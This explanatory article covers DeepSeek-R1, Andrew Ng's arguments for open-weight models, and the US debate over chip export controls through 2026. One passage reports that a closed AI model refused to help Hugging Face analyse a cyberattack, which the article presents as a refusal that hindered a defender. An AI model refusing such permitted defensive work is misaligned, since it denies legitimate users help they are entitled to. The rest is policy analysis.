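# Andrew Ng on DeepSeek, US export controls and open-weight competition with China

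## DeepSeek-R1, open-weight models and US chip controls

DeepSeek-R1 is a large language model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. On mathematics and programming tests it scored about as well as o1, a reasoning model from the American company OpenAI. Anyone could download, run and change R1 for free. A week after the release, the share price of Nvidia, the American firm that designs most of the world's AI chips, fell by about a sixth in one day.

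The release of R1 set off an argument about US policy that was still going on at the end of 2026. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who founded the online school DeepLearning.AI and writes a weekly letter to AI developers, saw R1 as a sign that China was catching up and concluded that the United States should stop hampering open models. Others concluded that it should tighten its limits on selling chips to China. Both sides argue from the same facts about what DeepSeek released, what it spent and which chips it could legally buy.

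### DeepSeek, V3 and R1

DeepSeek began in Hangzhou in 2023 as an offshoot of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses machine learning to trade. Liang Wenfeng, who co-founded the fund in 2015, also runs DeepSeek. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, attributes much of the company's skill to its hedge fund origins. Such funds often run their own data centres and spend heavily on making them faster. By mid-2022 High-Flyer had bought more than 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, then the most advanced AI chips in the world. Only four other companies in China, all large technology companies, had that many.

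On 26 December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose model. A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine its output. V3 has 671 billion of them but uses only 37 billion for any one token (a word or piece of a word). Its "mixture of experts" design divides much of the network into small sub-networks. Each token goes through eight of 256 sub-networks, plus one that handles every token, according to The Batch (2025), the newsletter that carries Ng's letters. V3 therefore costs much less to train and run than its size suggests. In DeepSeek's own tests it came close to GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two of the leading American models of 2024.

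DeepSeek made R1 by further training the base version of V3. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method in detail. In the first experiment, the team gave the model problems with checkable answers, sampled 16 attempts at each, and scored every attempt mainly on whether the final answer was right. Training then made the attempts that beat the group's average more likely and the others less likely, without using any worked solutions. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its answers grew longer as training went on. The answers were also hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English, so the team added thousands of example solutions and more rounds of training to produce R1.

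R1 scored 79.8% on the AIME math exam, compared with 79.2% for o1. It trailed o1 on graduate-level science questions (71.5% to 75.7%) and a test of factual recall (30.1% to 47.0%). The o1 scores come from OpenAI because DeepSeek's researchers had trouble accessing o1 from mainland China. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens for R1, and Mok estimates in *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock* that using R1 instead of o1 saved about 90%.

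### Open weights, closed models and open source

Anyone can download, run and modify an open-weight model's trained parameters, usually without access to the training data. A closed model is available only through a service that its developer or a licensed host runs, so users never have a copy of the model. GPT-4o and o1 are closed, while V3 and R1 are open-weight. Someone who has downloaded R1 can run it on private machines without sending anything to DeepSeek, and can keep running it if the company closes or the Chinese government changes its policy.

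An open-weight model's licence determines what users may lawfully do with it. V3 first came under DeepSeek's own licence, which allowed commercial use but prohibited military applications, as The Decoder's *Deepseek V3 emerges as China's most powerful open source language model* notes. For R1, DeepSeek chose the MIT licence, a standard software licence. Under the text in SPDX's *MIT License*, anyone may use, copy, modify, distribute and sell the work if they include the copyright and permission notice with every copy. In its release note, DeepSeek (2025) also allowed distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. DeepSeek had itself used R1's outputs to train six smaller models, built on open weights from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, and it published those too. In March 2025 it released an improved V3 under the MIT licence, as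 SiliconANGLE's *DeepSeek releases improved V3 model under MIT license* (2025) reported.

DeepSeek calls R1 "fully open-source", and much of the debate uses the phrase just as loosely. R1 does not meet the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the best-known definition of open-source software. Besides a permissive licence on the weights, the AI definition requires the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent one. DeepSeek describes the data behind V3's base model only in general terms, as web pages and e-books, and Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report* scores the company zero on disclosing how it acquires data.

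### The $5.6 million training run

The best-known number in the whole affair belongs to V3. DeepSeek published it in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), a month before the markets took notice. The unit is the GPU-hour, one AI chip working for one hour, and the chip is Nvidia's H800. Pre-training, the long stage in which the model learns from raw text, took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens. For 14.8 trillion tokens that makes 2,664,000. DeepSeek spent another 119,000 on teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on final tuning:

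2,664,000 + 119,000 + 5,000 = 2,788,000 GPU-hours

2,788,000 GPU-hours × $2 per GPU-hour = $5,576,000

The $2 an hour is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek had its own cluster of 2,048 H800s, so nobody paid this bill, and at $3 an hour the same run would come to about $8.4 million. The number of hours is plausible. Pre-training would take 54 days on 2,048 chips, which fits DeepSeek's statement that it took less than two months. University of Virginia researchers calculated in *Deeper Questions Raised by DeepSeek* (2025) that the company's methods would allow the reported efficiency on H800s, but they could not confirm that DeepSeek had used those chips.

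R1 needed further training on top of V3's. Guo and colleagues put this at 147,000 H800-hours in a later version of their paper, or $294,000 at the same rental price. Renting the chips for the final training of R1, including its V3 base, would therefore cost a little under $5.9 million.

That figure is far below what it cost to develop the model. DeepSeek says the V3 figure excludes earlier research and "ablation" experiments, in which researchers change or remove one component to see how much it matters. It also excludes any failed or abandoned runs. Because it counts only chip-hours, it leaves out salaries, data collection and the cost of serving the model to users. DeepSeek also tuned V3 partly on outputs from an early model of the R1 series, and the 5,000 hours of final tuning almost certainly don't include the making of that model.

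The $5.6 million figure also excludes the cost of buying the chips. Mok estimates that 10,000 A100s alone would cost close to $80 million, and outside estimates of DeepSeek's total stock, whose origins are in dispute, run to tens of thousands of chips. It is therefore misleading to compare the figure, which covers the rental cost of one training run, with the billions that American companies spend on data centres. The figure is more useful for comparing one final training run with another. By that measure, V3 still looks very efficient. The Batch estimated that it took less than a tenth of the GPU time of Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest open-weight model at the time, and V3 beat that model on the tests DeepSeek reported.

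### Chip controls from October 2022 to January 2025

DeepSeek trained on H800s because American law kept better chips out of China. Chip controls are the US rules that limit exports of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment, above all to China. Two properties of a chip matter for understanding these rules: processing power, which is how many calculations it performs per second, and interconnect speed, which is how quickly it exchanges data with other chips. Training a large model splits the work across thousands of chips that must keep exchanging results, so slow links leave them idle much of the time.

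The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security announced the controls in their modern form on 7 October 2022, in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). They required licences for advanced chips going to China and for items bound for Chinese supercomputers. They also restricted the equipment and American expertise that Chinese factories would need to make advanced chips themselves. The Bureau cited military concerns, including weapons of mass destruction and faster battlefield decisions, as well as China's surveillance of its own citizens.

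The rules covered chips that exceeded set thresholds for both processing power and interconnect speed. That stopped sales to China of the A100 and its successor, the H100, which has never been legal to sell there. According to CSIS, officials expected Chinese buyers to fall back on the 2017 V100, because designing a new chip to fit under the thresholds would normally take years. They did not know that Nvidia could alter finished chips. Its chips contain tiny electrical fuses, which the company can blow to switch off a defective part. Nvidia blew fuses on A100s to slow their links and sold them to China as the A800. The H800 took some re-engineering, but it similarly kept processing power close to the H100's while slowing the links between chips.

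To work around the slow links between chips, DeepSeek's engineers wrote software for V3 that schedules data transfers while the chips are calculating, which removes most of the delay. The analyst Ben Thompson, whom CSIS cites, considers this strong evidence that the company used H800s, because the technique helps most when bandwidth is limited.

Former officials told CSIS that the government had understood the problem by December 2022, but it did not change the thresholds until October 2023, when it blocked the A800 and H800 too. Nvidia's disclosed sales to China in the intervening year came to more than $9 billion, though not all of that was for AI chips.

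Nvidia responded with another chip for the Chinese market, the H20. This time it cut processing power heavily but kept memory and links fast. The H20 is poor for training large models but good for inference, which means running a finished model for users. Inference depends much more on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory. Exports of the H20 to China were still legal when R1 came out, though the new administration was considering a ban. In November 2024 the US government had also ordered the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to stop making advanced chips destined for China.

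The last step, the "AI diffusion" rule, came on 13 January 2025, a week before R1 was released and Joe Biden left office. It extended chip controls from a list of adversaries to most of the world. Close allies kept nearly free access to American chips, a large middle group that included Israel, Saudi Arabia and Singapore faced caps on the total computing power they could import, and China, Russia and some two dozen other countries remained shut out. Exporters had 120 days to comply with most of the rule, but never had to. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* records that in May 2025 the Bureau announced it would rescind the rule and told its officials not to enforce it.

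### The market on 27 January 2025

By Monday 27 January, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most-downloaded free app in Apple's US store. Nvidia's shares fell about 17% that day. Mok puts the loss in market value at $589 billion and says the shares rose about 9% the next day, which left them roughly 10% below their price before the fall.

The worry was that if a good model needed far fewer chips than expected, Nvidia would sell fewer of them. Some analysts replied with the Jevons paradox, the observation that using a resource more efficiently often raises total consumption, because cheaper use attracts more users. President Trump called the release "a wake-up call" for American industry, and said it would be a positive development if it meant reaching the same result for less money.

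### Chips and models as separate questions

The diffusion rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, a level that no known model had reached. This was a model restriction, meaning a law or rule that limits the release, export or use of AI models themselves. The US government had never before controlled exports of model weights. The law firm Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* (2025) describes the control as covering only certain advanced closed-weight models. Weights that a developer had published needed no licence. The Bureau's reason was that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks at the time, according to a passage reproduced in *The open weight paradox*, an essay on the forum LessWrong. The Trump administration made a similar choice in August 2026, when it left open models out of its voluntary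 scheme for testing advanced AI, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026).

Governments can limit the spread of advanced chips more easily than the spread of published model weights. Advanced chips are physical products from a handful of manufacturers, so a government can license each shipment and try to trace where it goes. Weights are files, and once DeepSeek had posted R1, people everywhere made copies that no authority could recall. Congress could forbid American companies to publish their own weights, or forbid American agencies and businesses to use Chinese ones, but neither law would remove the copies of R1 in other countries.

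A position on one policy therefore does not commit anyone to a position on the other. Someone can want to deny China the H20 and also want American companies to publish as many open-weight models as possible, believing that both help the United States stay ahead. Someone else can favour selling chips to China while keeping Chinese models out of federal offices. The evidence relevant to each policy also differs. How much DeepSeek gained from a year of legal H800 sales is relevant to chip controls, while the number of American companies that build on R1 and its successors is relevant mainly to model restrictions.

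## What Andrew Ng argued in January 2025 and since

Andrew Ng is one of the best-known teachers of machine learning. He teaches at Stanford University and co-founded Coursera, which sells online courses. He also co-founded Google Brain, a research group that trained neural networks with far more computing power than was usual at the time. From 2014 to 2017 he was chief scientist at Baidu, the Chinese search company, so he had worked in both the US and Chinese AI industries before DeepSeek released R1.

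Ng also has a financial interest in cheap models. He founded AI Fund, which starts companies that apply AI to particular industries, mostly using models that others have trained. Models are an expense for these companies, so they benefit from good free ones from any country. His other interests are more mixed. In March 2026 The Batch's *Nvidia’s Open Salvo, OpenAI’s Amazon Deal, Grok Cuts Video Prices* disclosed that he sits on Amazon's board. Amazon has invested billions in OpenAI and Anthropic, whose leading models are closed, but it also rents out computing power for running open-weight models. The same issue disclosed his personal investment in Artificial Analysis, a firm whose AI model rankings he has cited in his letters.

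### The January 2025 letter

Ng published his response to R1 about a week after its release, in *Three Takeaways from DeepSeek’s Big Week* (2025). Its argument about US policy has four premises:

1. Chinese developers are catching up with American ones in generative AI.
2. Open-weight models are a key part of the AI supply chain, and many companies will use them.
3. Some American companies are pushing for regulation that would stifle open models, and they do so by exaggerating hypothetical dangers such as human extinction.
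4. A model reflects the values of the country it comes from.

Ng concludes that if the United States keeps hampering open models, Chinese ones will take over this layer of the industry. A large number of companies would then rely on models whose values are far more Chinese than American.

Ng cites other Chinese models besides DeepSeek's as evidence that China is catching up. He writes that the United States was well ahead when OpenAI launched ChatGPT in November 2022, but that two years later Qwen, Kimi, InternVL and DeepSeek had closed much of the gap, and Chinese video generators had at times seemed to lead. He does not say that China had overtaken the United States. He thinks people were slow to notice that the gap had narrowed, since even his friends in China still believed their country was behind. R1's test results support him on mathematics and programming, though R1 was well short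 of o1 on factual recall.

To explain why companies will use open-weight models, Ng turns to price. OpenAI charged $60 per million output tokens for o1, and DeepSeek charged $2.19 for R1:

$60 ÷ $2.19 ≈ 27

Ng rounds this up to "nearly 30x". A business whose application produced 100 million output tokens a month would pay $6,000 with o1 and $219 with R1, if both models needed the same number of tokens.

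Ng sees the price gap as part of a longer trend in which open weights turn foundation models, the large general-purpose models others build on, into a commodity. Any company with suitable chips can download R1 and sell access to it without paying for its training. Competition between these companies then pushes the price close to the cost of running the model. This makes it hard for developers to recover their training costs, but it is very good for anyone building a customer service chatbot or a legal assistant on top of the model. Ng includes himself among those who benefit, since his teams had used Qwen for months and had already started thinking about new products because of R1.

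The $2.19 figure is weaker evidence for this mechanism than it looks, because it was DeepSeek's own price and competition between hosts of R1 cannot explain it. V3's efficient design probably accounts for part of the gap, and OpenAI's profit margin on o1 may account for more. Ng claims only that open weights have contributed to falling prices, which is easier to defend.

Ng also argues that scaling up, meaning training ever larger models on ever more chips, is not the only way to make progress. He was an early advocate of scaling, but by 2025 he thought that companies had raised billions on the promise that more money would predictably buy better models, and that other routes were getting too little attention. His example is DeepSeek's training run, which cost under $6 million, though he notes that the figure leaves out research costs. He still expects demand for chips to keep growing, as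 do the analysts who cited the Jevons paradox.

### Two gaps in the argument

Ng's warning depends on the claim that the United States was already hampering open models, yet he names no law that did so. The diffusion rule had just exempted published weights, and President Trump had revoked Joe Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. An unsigned comment in the same issue, The Batch's *Reinforcement Learning Heats Up, White House Orders Muscular AI Policy*, criticises that order for treating the amount of computing used in training as a measure of risk, but concedes that the government's AI Safety Institute had not hampered progress as much as some had feared. The newsletter ends its news items with unsigned comments like this one, so they are not safe evidence of Ng's own view. What Ng describes is mostly lobbying for rules that did not yet exist. Such lobbying can still do harm, because a company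 may hesitate to publish a model if it expects to be liable later for what others do with it.

His point about commodities suggests another reason American companies might not publish their weights. If open weights make it hard to earn back the cost of training, a company that has spent billions will want to keep its model closed even where no regulator objects. Chinese companies face the same pressure. In June 2026 The Batch reported that Alibaba had kept the weights of its best Qwen models closed since late 2025, apparently to earn more from them. In an unsigned comment, the newsletter said that AI companies need to find ways to turn open weights into revenue.

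In the letter, Ng gives no example or evidence for his claim about values. He presumably means things like how a model answers questions about Taiwan or human rights. A business that downloads an open-weight model can retrain it to change some of those answers, so the model's origin matters less than it would with a closed Chinese model. But many businesses will never do this, and they would get whatever values the developer put in.

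### What Ng wrote about chips in January 2025

Chip controls come up only once in the January letter. Ng writes that DeepSeek's engineers had to find many optimisations to train on H800s instead of H100s, and that the "U.S. AI chip embargo" was part of the reason. ("Embargo" is too strong, since Nvidia could legally sell the H800 to China until October 2023.)

Ng criticizes regulation of open models, which he blames on American companies. He does not ask the government to lift or loosen the chip controls, or say that they failed. His remark about the H800 is consistent with the view that the controls backfired by making a rival more efficient, but also with the view that they forced DeepSeek to spend scarce engineering talent on a problem its American competitors did not have. Anyone using the letter to argue against chip controls must also assume that the gains in efficiency outweighed the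 loss of computing power.

### Chips in the later letters

Ng became more critical of the controls over the following year. In his late July letter, *High Stakes for Nations in the Great AI Race* (2025), he writes that the controls gave Huawei and other Chinese companies "a strong incentive to invest heavily" in their own technology. His example is Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which links 384 chips to compete with an Nvidia system of 72 more powerful ones. He compares Huawei's approach to that of China's car industry, which struggled to match Western petrol engines and then got ahead by betting on electric vehicles. He adds that it is not yet clear how well Huawei's approach will work.

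By late September he was more confident. China had just barred its major technology companies from buying Nvidia chips, and in *High Stakes in the U.S.-China AI Chip Race* (2025) Ng took this as a sign that the country could break away from American chip designs. He also pointed to DeepSeek-R1-Safe, trained on 1,000 Huawei chips. Neither fact proves much, because a government may accept worse chips for a while to give its own manufacturers customers, and R1-Safe was adapted from R1. Adapting an existing model takes far less computing than training a new one from scratch.

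In both letters, Ng worried most about Taiwan, where TSMC makes the vast majority of the most advanced chips. If China learned to do without TSMC before the United States did, a blockade, a war or an earthquake would hurt the United States much more. He called for more chip factories in more countries but not for selling more chips to China, although his account of Huawei's incentives could have led him to do so.

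Ng first criticised a particular chip control in January 2026, objecting to its effect on countries friendly to the US. *The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026) discusses why many countries want to use AI without depending on a foreign power that could cut them off. Ng lists American actions that encouraged this, including financial sanctions that shut off ordinary Russians' credit cards in 2022, tariffs on allies and threats to take over Greenland. He also includes Biden's diffusion rule, which he says limited how easily many nations, including allies, could buy AI chips. Exporters never had to comply with most of that rule, so it limited purchases much less than he implies. Its publication could still have alarmed governments that faced a cap.

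In the same letter, Ng says that there are no good substitutes for chips designed in the United States and made in Taiwan, which is hard to reconcile with what he wrote in September. The two statements could both be true if Huawei's chips are good enough for a government determined to use them but not for a buyer with a free choice. Ng does not discuss the difference between the statements. Whether good substitutes exist also matters for his advice to other countries, because an open-weight model protects its users from losing access to the model but not to the chips they need to run it.

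In June 2026 Ng generalized the point, arguing that when one country threatens another's access to a technology, the other will rationally look for alternatives. He wrote that China's chipmaking sped up after the American controls, just as American efforts to find other sources of rare earths sped up after China threatened to withhold them. Advocates of chip controls can agree with that and still think the controls are worthwhile if the alternatives take long enough to develop.

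### Open models and regulation in the later letters

On open models Ng soon got much of what he wanted from Washington. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 explicitly supported them, and he called it "a very positive step". In the same letter he wrote that China already dominated open models. The leaderboards of Artificial Analysis and LMArena both put American models first among closed ones and Chinese models first among open ones. (The LMArena ranking answers any worry about his investment in the other.)

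The outcome he had warned of arrived within six months, while federal policy was becoming friendlier to open models. Earlier lobbying may have done its damage by then, but Ng gave a different explanation in July. He described Chinese AI companies as being in a life-or-death struggle in which they undercut each other's prices and poach each other's staff, so knowledge spreads fast. American companies keep their methods secret, which he called a reasonable business strategy, and then pay enormous sums to hire people who know a rival's secrets. Neither habit results from regulation, so if this account is right, not regulating open models would not be enough to put American ones back in front. Ng also wrote that the Action Plan will not sustain the American lead by itself.

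His attitude to Chinese open models also softened. In January 2025 he treated their spread as a threat to American values. In *The Rise of Sovereign AI* he reports their rapid adoption outside the United States without that warning, as one result of other countries' distrust of Washington. He regrets the distrust but sees a benefit in more competition and support for open source. He argues that a country can rely on open models as it relies on Linux, the free operating system, because nobody can take either away.

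In March 2026, Ng wrote that governments should limit applications that harm people, whether or not they use AI. He also supported a White House proposal for a federal law that would override state limits on AI development.

He made a larger concession in June, after Anthropic's Mythos model proved very good at finding security flaws in software. Ng expects such tools to favour defenders in the long run, because defenders can fix the flaws they find. But he wrote in The Batch that until then, attackers may find flaws that defenders have not had the resources to fix, which he called "a legitimate risk". A new executive order increased defensive work and set up a voluntary scheme for companies to share their most advanced models with the government. Ng thought the order was a close call but "a reasonable compromise". He still worried about overreaction, which he compared to the rules in some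 American states that require hundreds of hours of training to braid hair for money.

However, Ng opposed the compulsory controls on access that came later the same month. The Commerce Department required a licence for any foreign national to use Mythos or its public version, Fable, and Anthropic responded by switching Fable off for everyone. Ng also objected to Anthropic's own ban on using Fable to build competing models.

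In *When Guardrails Go Wrong* (2026), his letter of late July, Ng argued that open models make the world safer. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had used a Chinese one to analyse a cyberattack after a closed model refused to help. Ng also quoted David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, as saying that it is foolish to limit American models on tasks that Chinese ones perform freely. The incident is a good example of how a refusal can hinder a defender. But Ng did not return to the risk he had accepted in June, that attackers would get such tools before defenders had fixed their systems. Publishing the weights of a model as capable as Mythos would give it to attackers and defenders at the same time, and nobody could withdraw it.

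Ng's account of who is behind the push for regulation has hardly changed since January 2025. In July 2026 he accused the makers of closed models of stepping up their lobbying because open models had almost caught up. According to The AI Wire's summary, *Andrew Ng* (2026), he again said in an interview the following month that a handful of large labs were spreading fear to get rules that protect them. Such companies stand to gain from rules that burden their open competitors, which is a good reason to check their claims but doesn't show that the claims are false. Anthropic had a commercial interest in describing Mythos as dangerous, but Ng still concluded that the risk to unpatched software was real.

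## The case that DeepSeek made chip controls more necessary

Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Nine days after R1's release, he published an essay called *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. In it, he argues that cheaper training makes advanced chips more valuable, so the United States has more reason than before to keep them from China. He rejects the idea that DeepSeek had made chip controls pointless.

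Anthropic has a commercial interest in this conclusion. It sells closed models that compete with DeepSeek's, and chip controls hold back its Chinese rivals while leaving more chips for American buyers. But the essay does not argue for restricting models. As the programmer Simon Willison (2025) noticed, it never mentions that DeepSeek publishes its weights.

### Amodei's three dynamics

Amodei starts with scaling, the principle that spending more on training gives steadily better results. In his made-up example, a $1 million model solves 20% of a set of coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40%, and a $100 million model solves 60%.

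At the same time, the cost of any given result falls as methods and chips improve. An idea that doubles efficiency lets a company reach 40% for $5 million instead of $10 million. Amodei guesses that costs fall about fourfold a year. Ashley Lin and Lennart Heim give figures that lead to the same rate in RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025). Better algorithms have halved the compute needed for a given result every eight months, and chips have doubled their performance per dollar every two years:

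2^(12/8) × 2^(12/24) = 2^1.5 × 2^0.5 = 4

Occasionally a new training method gives companies another way to improve their models. The latest was reinforcement learning, the reward-based training behind o1 and R1. Companies had spent so little on it that raising spending from $100,000 to $1 million still brought huge gains. Amodei called this a "crossover point", at which several companies could make good reasoning models, and predicted that it would end quickly as companies spent more.

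### Whether V3 was unusually cheap

Amodei compares V3 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic had trained 9 to 12 months before he wrote. At a fourfold fall per year, an equally good model should have become three to four times cheaper by then. He also judges that V3 trailed the American models by a factor of about two, meaning that a company could have reached V3's level with half the compute even using the older methods. A V3 that cost an eighth as much would therefore have been on trend:

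4 × 2 = 8

Amodei says only that Sonnet cost "a few $10M's". DeepSeek's figure for V3 was $5.576 million, and eight times that is about $45 million. V3 was exactly on trend if Sonnet cost that much, and more expensive than the trend predicts if Sonnet cost less. If costs fell threefold instead of fourfold, the break-even figure drops to about $33 million. Nobody outside Anthropic can tell which is right without knowing what Sonnet cost, and the factor of two is Amodei's own estimate. But his figures do refute the claim that DeepSeek did for $6 million what had cost American companies billions.

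### Cheaper training and millions of chips

Like the analysts who cited the Jevons paradox, Amodei expects cheaper training to raise demand for chips. He argues that more intelligent models are so valuable that companies spend their savings on building them. A company that learns to train its $100 million model for $50 million will still spend $100 million or more, and get a better model.

Heim and Sihao Huang similarly write in the newsletter ChinaTalk that greater efficiency lets small developers reach existing capabilities with fewer chips, but also lets the largest developers build more powerful systems. Because DeepSeek had published its methods, American companies could use them on much larger clusters.

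Amodei expected AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" to arrive most likely in 2026 or 2027, and to require millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. He was sure that several American companies would have the chips. If China got them too, the world would be "bipolar", with such AI on both sides. He thought China might then pull ahead, because it could direct more of its talent and money to military uses and had a larger industrial base. If China could not get the chips, the world would be "unipolar", at least for a while, and the United States and its allies might make their lead last by using their AI to build better AI.

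That last step is the least certain, and Amodei presents it only as a possibility. China might also steal the weights of a finished model instead of training its own. It would still need many chips to run the model for millions of users, so someone who accepts Amodei's argument has good reason to care about inference chips such as the H20, which he wanted banned.

### Late rules and weak enforcement

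Heim and Huang argue that the controls introduced in 2022 failed to stop R1 because real restrictions began only in October 2023. By then DeepSeek had bought H800s, which worked about as well for its purposes as H100s. Data centres already in China kept running after the rules changed, so the effect would come later, when Chinese companies needed to replace or expand them. They also note that AI companies typically use 60–80% of their compute to serve users, so a shortage hurts even a company that can train an excellent model.

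Gregory Allen, who wrote the CSIS paper, is less confident. He thinks controls can at best slow China down, and only if the United States prevents large-scale smuggling and keeps Huawei from producing a good alternative to Nvidia's chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security had fewer than 600 employees and just under $200 million a year to police all controlled exports, of which chips are a small part.

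Allen's sources told him that Huawei had used shell companies to obtain more than 2 million dies, the pieces of silicon that do a chip's calculations, from TSMC. Each of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips needs two dies, and about three-quarters of the chips survive assembly:

2,000,000 ÷ 2 × 0.75 = 750,000 chips

DeepSeek reportedly found that a 910C gives about 60% of an H100's inference performance, so this stock could match roughly 450,000 H100s. Allen concluded that China would have millions of Huawei chips within a year or two. He still saw value in the controls, because those chips were much worse for training and had poor software.

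### The argument that controls backfired

Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) appeared the same day as Amodei's essay and reached the opposite conclusion. It argues that scarcity forced Chinese engineers to use compute efficiently, while American companies with plenty of chips had less reason to do so. Brookings considers it inevitable that China will make leading chips of its own, and argues that it will then have both the chips and the efficient methods. Ng later made a related argument about hardware, that the controls gave Huawei a reason to invest.

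Chip-control advocates reply that every AI company already wants to cut its costs. RAND adds that if less compute produced better innovation, poorly funded startups would lead the industry. Scarcity also limits the number of experiments a company can run. CSIS points out that Nvidia could sell every chip it made, so without the controls, most of the extra chips China bought would have been ones that otherwise went to American customers.

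Brookings is right about some of DeepSeek's work, such as its software for getting around the H800's slow links. But DeepSeek published the technique, and it doesn't follow that the company would have achieved less with better chips.

Ng's point about Huawei is harder to answer, since a guaranteed home market helps a chipmaker pay for years of poor products. But China wanted such a market before the controls. CSIS describes an earlier policy that ordered government agencies to stop using foreign technology within three years, and says Huawei had an advanced AI chip ready for TSMC to make in 2020 when the first Trump administration cut Huawei off from TSMC. The controls probably made China's effort more urgent while making it harder for Huawei to manufacture the chips.

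### US chip policy at the end of 2026

American companies can now apply for licences to sell H20s and H200s to China, but not Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. The H200 is an improved H100 that is good for both training and inference. The policy is now looser, at least on paper, than the one Amodei wanted to tighten.

The Trump administration did what he had asked and halted H20 sales in April 2025, but reversed itself three months later (Becher, *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*). In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China in return for licences (Associated Press, *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight*, 2026). In December, President Trump announced that he would also allow H200 sales. John Moolenaar (2025), the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, objected that this could give China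 "potentially millions of chips" far better than its own.

BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) set out the conditions in January. The seller must show that the sale will not reduce the supply for American customers, that the buyer screens its own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States has tested the product. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) notes that the policy also covers less powerful chips, which would include the H20. According to Tom's Hardware, each H200 bound for China first passes through the United States, where the government collects a 25% duty.

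Few H200s reached China at first. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau, told Congress in July 2026 that exports had been "minimal" (AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips*, 2026). Beijing was partly responsible, and in August it let ByteDance and Tencent import a limited number (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Washington had reportedly licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but most of the chips had to stay outside mainland China.

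Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in a single quarter and stopped shipping them without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Amodei had put the cost of 50,000 such chips at about $1 billion, or $20,000 each, which would make the quarter's sales 120,000 chips. Two days after Nvidia's announcement, the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that the Bureau had approved more than 879,000. China seems to have received far fewer chips than Washington had approved.

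In the same week, on 19 November, the government also began requiring licences for advanced chips in data centres abroad that provide "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) adds that exporters now need licences to send such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the customer is American-owned.

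### Whether the controls limited Chinese developers

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but the ban on advanced chips. Advocates of the controls often also cite his remark that Chinese developers needed up to four times the compute for the same result. This is weaker evidence, because in the passage Heim and Huang quote, Liang attributes half of the handicap to less efficient use of data, which is unrelated to export rules.

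In early 2025 DeepSeek had to stop accepting new users as its app became popular. It blamed cyberattacks, but CSIS thinks it lacked the computing capacity. That August the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese officials had urged DeepSeek to train R1's successor on Huawei chips, and that the company had tried but gone back to Nvidia's after persistent technical problems. A company free to choose its chips probably would not have lost months this way.

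However, the controls did not leave DeepSeek with few chips. The consulting firm SemiAnalysis, citing anonymous industry sources, estimated that DeepSeek had 10,000 H100s, 10,000 H800s, 30,000 H20s and 10,000 older A100s. Only the H100s would have been illegal, and Nvidia has said that DeepSeek complied with the rules. Amodei accepts a similar total and concludes that DeepSeek was "not substantially more resource-constrained" than American companies. That helps him explain R1 without admitting that controls had failed, but it is hard to reconcile with the other advocates' claim that a lack of chips was already DeepSeek's main constraint. His case depends on what controls would do later, when the largest developers had millions of chips.

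By then Chinese companies had found ways around the controls. CSIS cites interviews with eight smuggling networks, each of which had completed deals worth more than $100 million. That fits Amodei's view that smugglers can hide $1 billion of trade but would struggle to hide $10 billion. But Chinese companies could also legally rent chips in other countries, a gap Brookings had pointed out in January 2025, almost two years before the government acted. The bank Jefferies expects the November 2026 rule to cost Nvidia between $44 billion and $62 billion in data-centre revenue in the next year, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Not all of that would be Chinese demand, since the rule also covers other sales in South-East Asia, but the estimate suggests that renting was a much larger trade than smuggling. Technopolis News also reports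 that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Blackwell chips, possibly rented abroad.

Huawei increased production more slowly than it wanted to. Its manufacturing partner, SMIC, planned to process 50,000 advanced wafers a month by the end of 2025. CSIS calculated that this could yield millions of Ascend chips a year if SMIC made nothing else, but considered that unlikely. Kessler told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei could make no more than 200,000 AI chips that year. In August 2026, James described Chinese chips as having cornered their home market, but Beijing had helped by keeping out most of Nvidia's chips. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that Beijing would rather build demand for its own chips than keep relying on better American ones.

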